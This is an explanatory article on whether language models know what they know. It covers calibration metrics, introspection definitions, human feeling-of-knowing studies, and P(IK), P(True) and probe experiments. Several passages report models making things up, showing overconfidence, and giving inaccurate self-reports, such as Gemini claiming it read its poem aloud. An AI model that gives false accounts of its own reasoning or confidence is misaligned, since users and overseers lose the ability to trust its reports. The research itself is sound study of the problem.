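# Whether language models know what they know: confidence, competence and self-monitoring

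## Why a model's confidence cannot be copied from human writers

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text, mostly written by people, to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A user can ask the model a question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. The model may reply with a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or it may refuse to answer. Researchers also measure confidence without asking the model, using the probabilities it computes while it writes or the activity inside the network. A lawyer who uses a model to look up statutes can check the low-confidence answers by hand, but this helps only if those are the answers that are wrong.

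Researchers in this field use "know" in a limited sense that doesn't imply belief or awareness. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled many answers to each question from a model and measured how well it knew the answer by the share that were correct.

Most factual statements are true or false regardless of who writes them, so a model that copies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produces a true statement. But "I'm sure it's Canberra" describes the person who wrote it. Someone who grew up there might write "I'm sure", while someone else writes "I don't know". A model trained on both learns how often each phrase follows such a question, and in what sort of conversation. Neither phrase shows whether the model itself has stored the fact, and no writer could have known that, because the model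 did not exist when they wrote.

### The argument from imitation

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on AI safety), sets the problem out formally. Behaviour cloning means training a system to make the recorded actions of human demonstrators as probable as possible, and the post treats prompting a model pretrained on human text as a scaled-up version of it. Write *x* for what the demonstrator does and *h* for something that the demonstrator has seen and the model has not. The best an imitator can do is to average over the possibilities:

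$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from the left-hand side has the same result as drawing a guess for *h* and then treating the guess as an observation. Suppose a historian with the archive open states flatly that a treaty dates from 4 May. A model without the archive draws a plausible date and states it just as flatly. When the model has stored more than the writer knew, it makes the opposite error and reproduces the writer's hesitation over facts it could have supplied. The same model can make both errors in different subjects. The post applies this reasoning to skill as well: a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will use a calculator too rarely, because they rarely needed one.

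Training on hand-written answers has the same problem, as *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) explains. If a model has stored a fact, showing it the question with the correct answer strengthens a useful link between the two. If it hasn't, the example pushes it to answer anyway, and to the extent that this generalizes, the model learns to make things up. The trainer cannot separate the two kinds of example without knowing what the model has stored. This also applies to demonstrations of "I don't know" and to training on a stronger model's answers, since the stronger model has stored different facts. The weaker model learns to assert things that only the stronger one had stored, and perhaps to decline questions it could have answered. Goldberg credits the core argument to a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Schulman listed a habit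 of completing patterns without expressing uncertainty among the causes of false answers.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that training that adjusts all of a model's weights may store the new fact, as pretraining does, in which case the model isn't lying when it states that fact. Goldberg had allowed for this, arguing that memorizing single answers does no harm but that trainers want behaviour that carries over to questions outside the training set. The second objection cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models trained on demonstrations invented less than models trained further with reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own outputs). Another commenter replied that this held only for the largest model. These comments don't settle how much fabrication imitation causes in practice, and they don't affect the narrower point that a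 demonstration doesn't indicate what the learner knows.

This argument applies to the words a model uses to express confidence, not to the probabilities it computes. Next-token training rewards accurate probabilities, and Kadavath and colleagues take it as established that language models produce well-calibrated ones on text like their training data. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, and these numbers depend on what it has stored. The same model may write "I'm certain" at whatever rate people write it. So the network contains something related to its knowledge, but imitation alone does not train the model to connect it to the phrase.

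An early chatbot shows how wide the gap can be. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, tested BlenderBot, a model pretrained on Reddit conversations, on trivia questions, and had people judge both the correctness and the tone of its replies. The chatbot answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. It answered 29.45% of them confidently, and only about 14% of those confident answers were right. The set-up exaggerates the effect somewhat, since it forced every reply to at least 20 tokens and so ruled out a bare "I don't know". Newer models have had much more training than this, and many still barely vary their confidence: *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026)

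 builds on earlier tests in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, asserts that a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested a version of that claim on models with public training data. For each of nearly 5,000 questions, they retrieved ten topical training texts, which resembled the question and answer, and ten generic ones, which resembled the request for a probability and the reply. They then used training gradients to estimate how strongly each text pushed the model towards the confidence it gave. In OLMo2-13B, the generic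 texts had the stronger influence more often, with 0.78 topical wins for each generic win. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the topical texts did, with a ratio of 1.42. The researchers concede that single estimates are noisy, but copied phrasing seems to dominate in some models and not in others.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rates, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, state the condition for a chosen answer Ŷ, a true answer Y and a confidence *c*:

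$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid c=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

No finite test can check every value of *p*, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin, weighted by the number of answers there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

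A calibration error of zero is perfect. The choice of bins affects the result. Jiang and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence *p* and the outcome *c*, which is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

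Lower is better, and a constant 0.5 always scores 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, that is, whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer. Count 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and then average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\left(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

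Here R and W are the sets of right and wrong answers, and each *n* is the size of the set it is marked with. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them doesn't change the score.

A model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, or good discrimination and poor calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all tie. Its user learns how often the model is right on average, but not which answers to check. A model that gives 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1 and very poor calibration. Real models often show a milder form of this second pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident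 about its success on tasks, though most ranked the tasks better than chance.

### Two models and 100 questions

Even good scores on both counts may reflect little self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get the 40 easy questions right and the 20 hard ones wrong. The remaining 40 are of middling difficulty, and A knows one half while B knows the other. Each model therefore gets 60 right and 40 wrong.

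If confidence depends only on difficulty, with 1 for easy questions, 0.5 for middling ones and 0 for hard ones, both models are perfectly calibrated, since each gets exactly half of the middling questions right. AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, giving one point if the right answer has higher confidence and half a point for a tie. Model A's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. Its 40 right answers to easy questions have higher confidence than all 40 wrong answers, which gives 1,600 points. Its 20 right answers to middling questions have higher confidence than the 20 wrong answers to hard questions, which gives 400 more, and tie with the 20 wrong answers to middling questions, which gives 200. The total is 2,200 out of 2,400, or about 0.92. The calculation for model B is identical.

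On the 40 questions where the models differ, every confidence is 0.5, so the AUROC is also 0.5. The score of 0.92 came from a rule that used no information about either model.

| How confidence is set | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, all 100 | AUROC, middling 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 for every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By difficulty alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| By difficulty, but 0.6 for middling questions the model knows and 0.4 for those it does not | 0.16 | 0.064 | 1 | 1 |
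| 1 for every question the model knows, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model in the third row has real information about itself but adjusts its confidence too little in response, so its ECE is worse than the difficulty rule's. Anyone who compared the two on ECE alone would prefer the one without self-knowledge. AUROC over all 100 questions favours the model with self-knowledge, but only by 1 to 0.92. If only 20 questions were of middling difficulty, with 50 easy and 30 hard, the difficulty rule would already score 0.98.

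Many questions are answered correctly by some models but not others. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design with different training data, and found 650 trivia questions that only the first got right and 826 that only the second did. They warn in a footnote that a model trained to predict its own success could be learning how hard a question is in general. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models got 90.5% of the questions right, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models also share many errors. Those that missed a question in that test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both erred on a question in HELM, a public benchmark collection, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

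### Where a good signal could come from

Four sources could give a model confidence that tracks its success: text about how hard questions are, text about what language models can do, training on the model's own graded answers, and the model's internal state when it processes the question. They differ in what they could contribute on the 40 middling questions.

Human writing contains many clues about how hard a question is. Quiz books grade their questions by difficulty, teachers complain about the topics that students fail, and obscure people appear in few documents. Even simple features of wording help. Mielke and colleagues found that questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" were harder for their chatbot. These clues describe the question and are available to any reader, so they give A and B the same confidence.

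Writing about language models is a better guide to a model's reliability, since a model can learn from it that systems like itself invent citations or make mistakes in long multiplication. But much of it describes earlier models, and it rarely covers individual facts. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) recommends that developers ideally remove passages about a system's capabilities from its training text before training it to introspect, so that it cannot take its answers from them. There is evidence that models do rely on a general picture of AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. When the models could see the test items, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it about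 as well, at 0.28. The study tested conduct, such as giving in to pushback, and the result might not hold for factual knowledge.

Grading a model's answers shows which questions that model gets right, which no library records. A developer runs the model on many questions, marks its answers, and trains it on the marks. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several projects that build training sets this way, teaching a model to decline the questions it got wrong and answer the ones it got right. Kadavath and colleagues used such marks to train P(IK), a prediction of success made before the model answers. Reinforcement learning can also use marks, in the form of rewards. Goldberg suggests a high score for a right answer, a lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, for example, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when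 the chance of being right exceeds 75%, so the best policy requires some estimate of that chance.

Training on the marks may not teach the model to inspect what it has stored. If A's half of the middling questions is chemistry and B's is geography, each model can learn its strong subject from training, and its confidence will then separate the two halves without any such inspection. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) interprets its own results similarly. Training improved models' predictions about themselves, and tests of transfer between models suggested that they had become better at modelling behaviour, but gave no direct evidence that they had privileged access to the causes of that behaviour.

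The remaining source is the network's state when it is asked the question. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as acquiring knowledge that originates from internal states and that training data neither contains nor implies. If A's activity differs when it is asked for a fact it can recall, that difference could distinguish the individual middling questions it can answer from those it can't, even within a single subject.

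Researchers have two common ways to look for such a difference. The simpler uses token log-probabilities. A model writes an answer token by token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so their logarithms add up:

$$\log P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{i}\log P(y_i\mid X,\,y_{<i})$$

The term *y*<sub><*i*</sub> stands for the tokens already written. Long answers get low totals because they are long, so Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens when they used this measure. Wording also affects the probability. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer to a reading question was "devoted", but the model gave that word a probability of 0.04 and gave "dedicated" 0.94. A low token probability can mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that it would have worded it differently.

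The other method reads the hidden state, the list of numbers (often thousands of them) that represents the text so far at one layer and position inside the model. Researchers record the hidden state *h* at the end of each question, mark the model's answers, and fit a small classifier known as a probe. In its simplest form the probe learns one weight per number, plus a constant *b*, and squeezes the weighted sum into a probability:

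$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers then test the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, on questions it has not seen. Mielke and colleagues trained a somewhat larger classifier on their chatbot's hidden states, and it predicted correctness with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018. That figure makes the classifier look better than it was, because always guessing 4.8%, the chatbot's overall accuracy, would have given an ECE of zero. Hidden states also encode a question's topic and phrasing, so a probe can predict correctness from information about the question alone. In the same study, BERT, a separate language model with no access to the chatbot's hidden states, predicted the chatbot's correctness about as well.

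## What would count as a model monitoring its own knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether a model's prediction of its own errors counts as self-knowledge if an outside model such as BERT can predict them equally well. They disagree because their definitions of introspection "diverge sharply", as Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) put it in *Me, Myself, and π*. Some definitions require a model to have information about itself that outsiders lack, while others require only that the state a model reports causes the report.

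### Knowing more than an outsider

Philosophers say that people have "privileged access" to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues say that a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same query, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, because the training data or the prompt is likely to contain it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be introspective if trainers never marked the model's multiplication wrong. If they often did, M2 could draw the same conclusion from the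 marks.

Nobody can give M2 the whole training set of a commercial model, so Binder and colleagues trained M2 on examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that this would work about as well. To test confidence in a similar way, researchers would train M2 on a record of which questions M1 got right, then ask both models which new questions M1 will get right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require that an introspective process give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process may make mistakes, and an outsider may match its reliability by using more computation. Aoki and colleagues instead require that the model's internal states encode the information and that nobody could reliably recover it from the model's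 input and output texts.

The same result can count as self-monitoring under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a probe uses A's hidden states to predict whether A will answer a question correctly, and is as accurate as A's own reports. Under Aoki and colleagues' definition, the probe doesn't count against A, because the outsider sees only text. Under Song and colleagues' definition it might, because a simple probe adds very little computation once A has processed the question.

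### A report caused by the state it describes

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define introspection without reference to an outside observer. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. In one of their two cases, they asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done that, and it was most likely imitating human writers.

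Their other case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token and that the model can't read directly. Gemini wrote a plain sentence about elephants at a low temperature and a nearly surreal one at a high temperature, and each time it correctly inferred the setting from what it had written. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced Gemini's report of the temperature.

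Song and colleagues object that a state can cause an accurate report of itself without the reporter having any special access to it. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake, and the person correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues also repeated the Gemini test with four newer models at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence. In a further test, models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

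The experiments undermine Comșa and Shanahan's example more than their definition, because the definition requires accurate reports and reports at chance level aren't accurate. The thermometer is a more serious problem for them, because it meets the definition but what it does still doesn't look like introspection.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a narrower causal standard that excludes the thermometer. It requires a report to be accurate and also grounded, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) explains as meaning that changing the state would change the report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. A model that assigns similar probabilities to "Canberra" and "Sydney"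 might produce vague wording without registering its uncertainty, which would not meet this last requirement.

Passing a causal test doesn't establish privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) examines reports whose causal structure researchers can check, but its results neither support nor rule out privileged access. To test for privileged access, researchers would have to train a different model to predict the first model's responses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the existing results on privileged access mixed.

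Confidence adds a difficulty that temperature doesn't, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world, which a model can't access directly, as Binder and colleagues note. A model that has stored "Sydney" as the capital of Australia could report its internal state faithfully and still be confidently wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of error in people for decades.

### How people know that they know

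A person who can't recall a name may still feel sure of knowing it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling is accurate. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe this as the first empirical research on the feeling. When people couldn't recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognize it, and then took a recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the judgements predicted fairly accurately which unrecalled answers people would recognize.

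Hart explained this by proposing an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory before the person retrieves it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares such a monitor to a computer's file directory, which shows that a file exists without opening it. It would save people from searching their memory for things they had never learned.

Later psychologists argued that people infer what they know from clues. Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe developed the cue-familiarity account, in which the feeling of knowing an answer depends on how familiar the cue seems (the question, or a word that prompts the memory). *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) summarizes their evidence. Showing people the cue in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing, even when it did not improve their memory, but showing them the answer in advance did not strengthen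 the feeling.

Koriat proposed that people instead judge whether they know something by what comes to mind during the search, such as a first letter, an association or a complete answer, and by how easily it comes. They can't check directly whether it is correct, so wrong fragments strengthen the feeling of knowing as well as right ones. The feeling is still usually accurate, because a fact in memory tends to produce more right fragments than wrong ones. Even the crude rule "I know it if any answer comes to mind" would work well if most of the answers that came to mind were right.

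The feeling should therefore fail on questions that bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat tested this with 36 students and 95 general-knowledge questions. The students wrote an answer if they had one, estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, and later took the multiple-choice test. Their estimates averaged 95% after a correct answer, 84% after a wrong one and 59% when they had written nothing. Even a wrong answer raised confidence considerably. Koriat suggests that right answers may have raised it more simply because they came to mind more easily.

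He measured discrimination with the gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, it converts to the AUROC scale as follows:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}$$

Gamma was 0.49 over all the questions, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75. It was 0.69 (an AUROC of about 0.85) on the 52 questions that students got right more often than wrong, and −0.05, no better than chance, on the 37 "deceptive" questions, which they got wrong more often than right. Fourteen students answered one deceptive question, "Who was the first Roman emperor?", and none wrote Augustus. When students were most confident about deceptive questions, they expected to be right 94% of the time but picked the right option 30.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

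Koriat concludes that people have "no privileged access" to the contents of their memory beyond what they can retrieve. This conclusion rules out Hart's monitor, but it is compatible with privileged access in the sense that Binder and colleagues use. Trying to remember something still gives a person evidence that other people don't have, even if the person has to draw an inference from it.

A model that relies on cues can still be monitoring its own knowledge, depending on where the cues come from. If a student doubts that she can name a Roman emperor because nothing comes to mind, she is using her own retrieval. If she doubts it because ancient history is hard, she is using a public cue that would apply equally to her classmates. She might also doubt it because she thinks she knows little about Rome. That cue is about her, but it would give her the same confidence for every question on the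 subject, including one whose answer she remembers.

People's own cues about what they know overlap with public ones. Koriat found that students had a stronger feeling of knowing about questions that many other students had tried to answer, even when they had written nothing themselves. Some questions seem to bring more to mind for almost everybody. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tries to remove the effect of public cues by controlling for topic, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, he also controls for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

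### Cases that the standards handle badly

A self-report can come from the state it describes and still be no more accurate than an outsider's prediction. A father who knows that his daughter skipped lunch can predict her hunger as well as she can report it, but her report still comes from her hunger. Similar scores from two models are ambiguous for the same reason. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama may have used the same patterns in its behavior that GPT-4o used, or it may have consulted its own state without becoming more accurate.

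The same problem affects a practical way of estimating confidence, in which a model answers a question ten times and reports how often the answers agree. Comșa and Shanahan say that a method of this kind would satisfy their definition, even if the model ran it out of the user's sight. Song and colleagues' definition would exclude it, because anyone else who could query the model could run the same check with the same amount of computation. The agreement still depends on what this model has stored, and another model's answers could not replace it. A user who wants to know which answers to check would have little reason to care whether the method was private.

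The opposite error arises when a model predicts its own success better than an outsider does because it has memorized its past scores. In the example of models A and B, A again knows the 20 middling questions on chemistry but not the 20 on geography. If a developer trains A on its scores, A acquires something like a lookup table, with high confidence for chemistry and low confidence for geography, and its AUROC on the 40 questions is 1. If B never sees those scores, A will predict its own success better than B can.

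Binder and colleagues' definition avoids this mistake in principle, because the outsider receives A's training data, including the marks. An experiment avoids it only if the researchers give the outsider those marks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the related point that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two had different training data or learn in different ways.

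Naphade and colleagues show how training can indirectly produce accurate self-reports. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to respond to 500 questions with random labels as its first or second word. They never trained it on questions about itself, but afterwards it was better at predicting which labels it would use. They describe this as learning to introspect. The improvement could also come from recalling an association learned in training, and an outsider with the same training data could have learned the labels too.

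Comșa and Shanahan's definition handles the lookup table somewhat better, because it requires the report to rest on the model's internal activity at the time. A looser reading would count the table as self-monitoring, since A's stored facts caused its marks, which caused its confidence. Changing A's facts but not the table would settle the matter. Suppose A loses five of its chemistry facts and gains five in geography. Its AUROC on the 40 questions falls from 1 to 0.75. On the ten questions that changed it is 0, because A is now confident about the five it gets wrong and doubtful about the five it gets right. A model that checked what it could currently retrieve would still score 1 on both sets.

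### Three questions for the evidence

AUROC directly measures whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Good calibration alone does not establish this. Binder and colleagues recommend testing on questions very different from those used in training, because a link between a question's features and the model's success is unlikely to hold for them.

To test whether a model's confidence is specific to that model, researchers can compare its predictions with an outsider's, or look only at questions that one model answers correctly and another does not. The result depends on what the outsider receives, which could be the question alone, a record of how the model's answers were marked, or the ability to query the model.

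If a model monitors its own knowledge, its confidence should change when that knowledge changes. An experimenter can test this by adding or removing a fact and measuring the model's confidence on the same question before and after. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test on behaviour. After they retrained GPT-4o to respond differently, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the retraining included no questions about the model itself.

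Different sources of confidence would be expected to give different answers:

| Source of confidence | Separates right from wrong | Specific to the model | Changes with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same high number every time | No | No | No |
| How hard the question is for most people | Yes | No | No |
| The model's past marks by subject | Yes | Yes | Only after new marks and retraining |
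| Agreement among the model's fresh answers | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The last row includes the word "usually" because of questions like the one about the Roman emperor. If an experimenter taught a model a false fact, the model might give the same wrong answer every time, and its confidence would rise as its accuracy fell. Its confidence would then track what it had stored, and Koriat's account gives no reason to expect more than that from people.

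## Predicting success before answering

A developer can mark a model's answers and train the model to predict the marks from the questions alone. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 and called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Later researchers often made similar predictions without retraining the model, by fitting a probe to its hidden states at the end of the question.

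### Training P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions. The model answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, where it picks tokens in proportion to its own probabilities. Each prompt opened with ten other questions and their answers, which kept the replies in a standard format so that a program could mark them by comparing text.

If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the researchers put 30 copies of the question into the training set, 20 with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then added a value head to the model, a small extra output that turns a hidden state into a single probability. They trained the head and the whole model together to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to the label. If a share *s* of the answers to a question were right and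 the model predicts *p*, the average loss over the copies is:

$$L(p)=-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero at *p* = *s*, so in this example the model does best by predicting two thirds. Each label is only a yes or a no, but together the labels train the model to predict its success rate.

The researchers applied the loss only at the last token of the question and read P(IK) at the same token during testing, before the model had written any of its answer. The head's output does not feed into the text that the model writes, so a user who asks the model how sure it is does not receive P(IK).

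A high success rate doesn't always mean the model knows something. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

They also tried training the model to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would then help the model greatly on new kinds of task. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head, which also let them read P(IK) at any token. They thought the natural-language version was worth trying again.

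### How P(IK) transferred to new tasks

The largest model had 52 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. They trained neither on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. To calculate AUROC, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

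| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

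After training on trivia alone, the model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and mostly underconfident on other tasks. On LAMBADA, it predicted a low chance of success for almost every item. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time.

A model trained to predict its success on trivia can rank arithmetic problems well by how likely it is to solve them, yet still assign them inaccurate probabilities. With trivia training alone, the AUROC on arithmetic was already 0.928, but the Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic. The high AUROC is less impressive than it looks because the problems ranged from "What is 4 plus 9?" to three-digit multiplication, so the length of the numbers alone would probably separate many of the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't.

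GSM8K is a better test of transfer, since neither version of the model had trained on it. Training on four tasks instead of one raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores on GSM8K are not very informative, because the model failed most of the problems and could have scored well by giving them all a low P(IK).

Transfer from trivia generally improved with size across models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a relevant article or a useful hint. Two models with different pretraining each gave slightly higher values to the questions that only it could answer. These models date from 2022 and are weak by current standards. The experiment also can't show how much the models could have predicted before training, because training changed all their weights.

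### P(True), a judgement after the answer

Researchers take the companion measure, P(True), after the model has proposed an answer. Kadavath and colleagues put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)". This requires no further training. The question is about the answer rather than the model, so a second model could judge just as well whether, for example, George Washington was the first US president.

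Without worked examples from the task, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher P(True) to right answers than to wrong ones, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50%. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt improved calibration considerably but AUROC much less.

A model's own answers may be harder for it to judge than options written by people, because it tends to produce wrong answers that it also rates as plausible. In line with this, models of every size could more easily judge answers from smaller models.

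P(True) improved when the prompt also contained several of the model's own attempts. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, the model must judge whether James Monroe was the third US president. The prompt lists five sampled answers: Thomas Jefferson twice, and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The list shows the model how much its answers vary. The gain was significant for short answers and smaller for GSM8K and computer code, where each attempt runs to many lines.

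Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, examined whether a check of this kind is worth the extra computation. He tested five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model chose the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. Phalod then measured P(True) for that option and compared it with the average and the sum of the option's token log-probabilities, neither of which requires a second prompt.

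The best results came from Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge. The average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.555, the sum gave 0.753 and P(True) gave 0.886. When Phalod kept only the most confident half of the answers, 36.2% were wrong under the average, 14.8% under the sum and 12.1% under P(True). So using the sum instead of the average achieved most of the reduction in errors, without asking the model anything. The comparison with the sum isn't exact, because summing sometimes selects a different option, and Phalod marked each method on its own choices.

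On TruthfulQA, P(True) gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.667, below the 0.742 from summed log-probabilities. TinyLlama's AUROC with P(True) was only 0.363, so its wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than its right ones. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.620 or 0.548, depending on the wording of the verification prompt. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a false statement that reads fluently, though he notes that the two sets also differ in other ways. His suggestion fits Koriat's results with people, whose confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy on questions that brought a wrong answer to mind.

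Some of the poor results may simply be due to guessing. On ARC-Challenge, TinyLlama and a distilled DeepSeek model got about 28% of the questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If most of their right answers were lucky, no measure of confidence could have distinguished them from the wrong ones. Phalod concludes that developers should validate P(True) on their own task before relying on it. He also found cases in which P(True) ranked answers better than the average log-probability but was less well calibrated.

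### Probes that read only the question

A probe can test whether a model's hidden states predict its success without any retraining of the model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple one on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered at temperature 0, and they averaged its hidden states at the last token of the questions it got right and, separately, of those it got wrong. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction *w*, and the score for a new question with hidden state *h* is its position along that direction:

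$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \mathrm{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score ranks questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, but it isn't a probability. The method needs little data. A set of 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000. The score predicted correctness poorly in the early layers, and its predictions stopped improving around the middle of the network.

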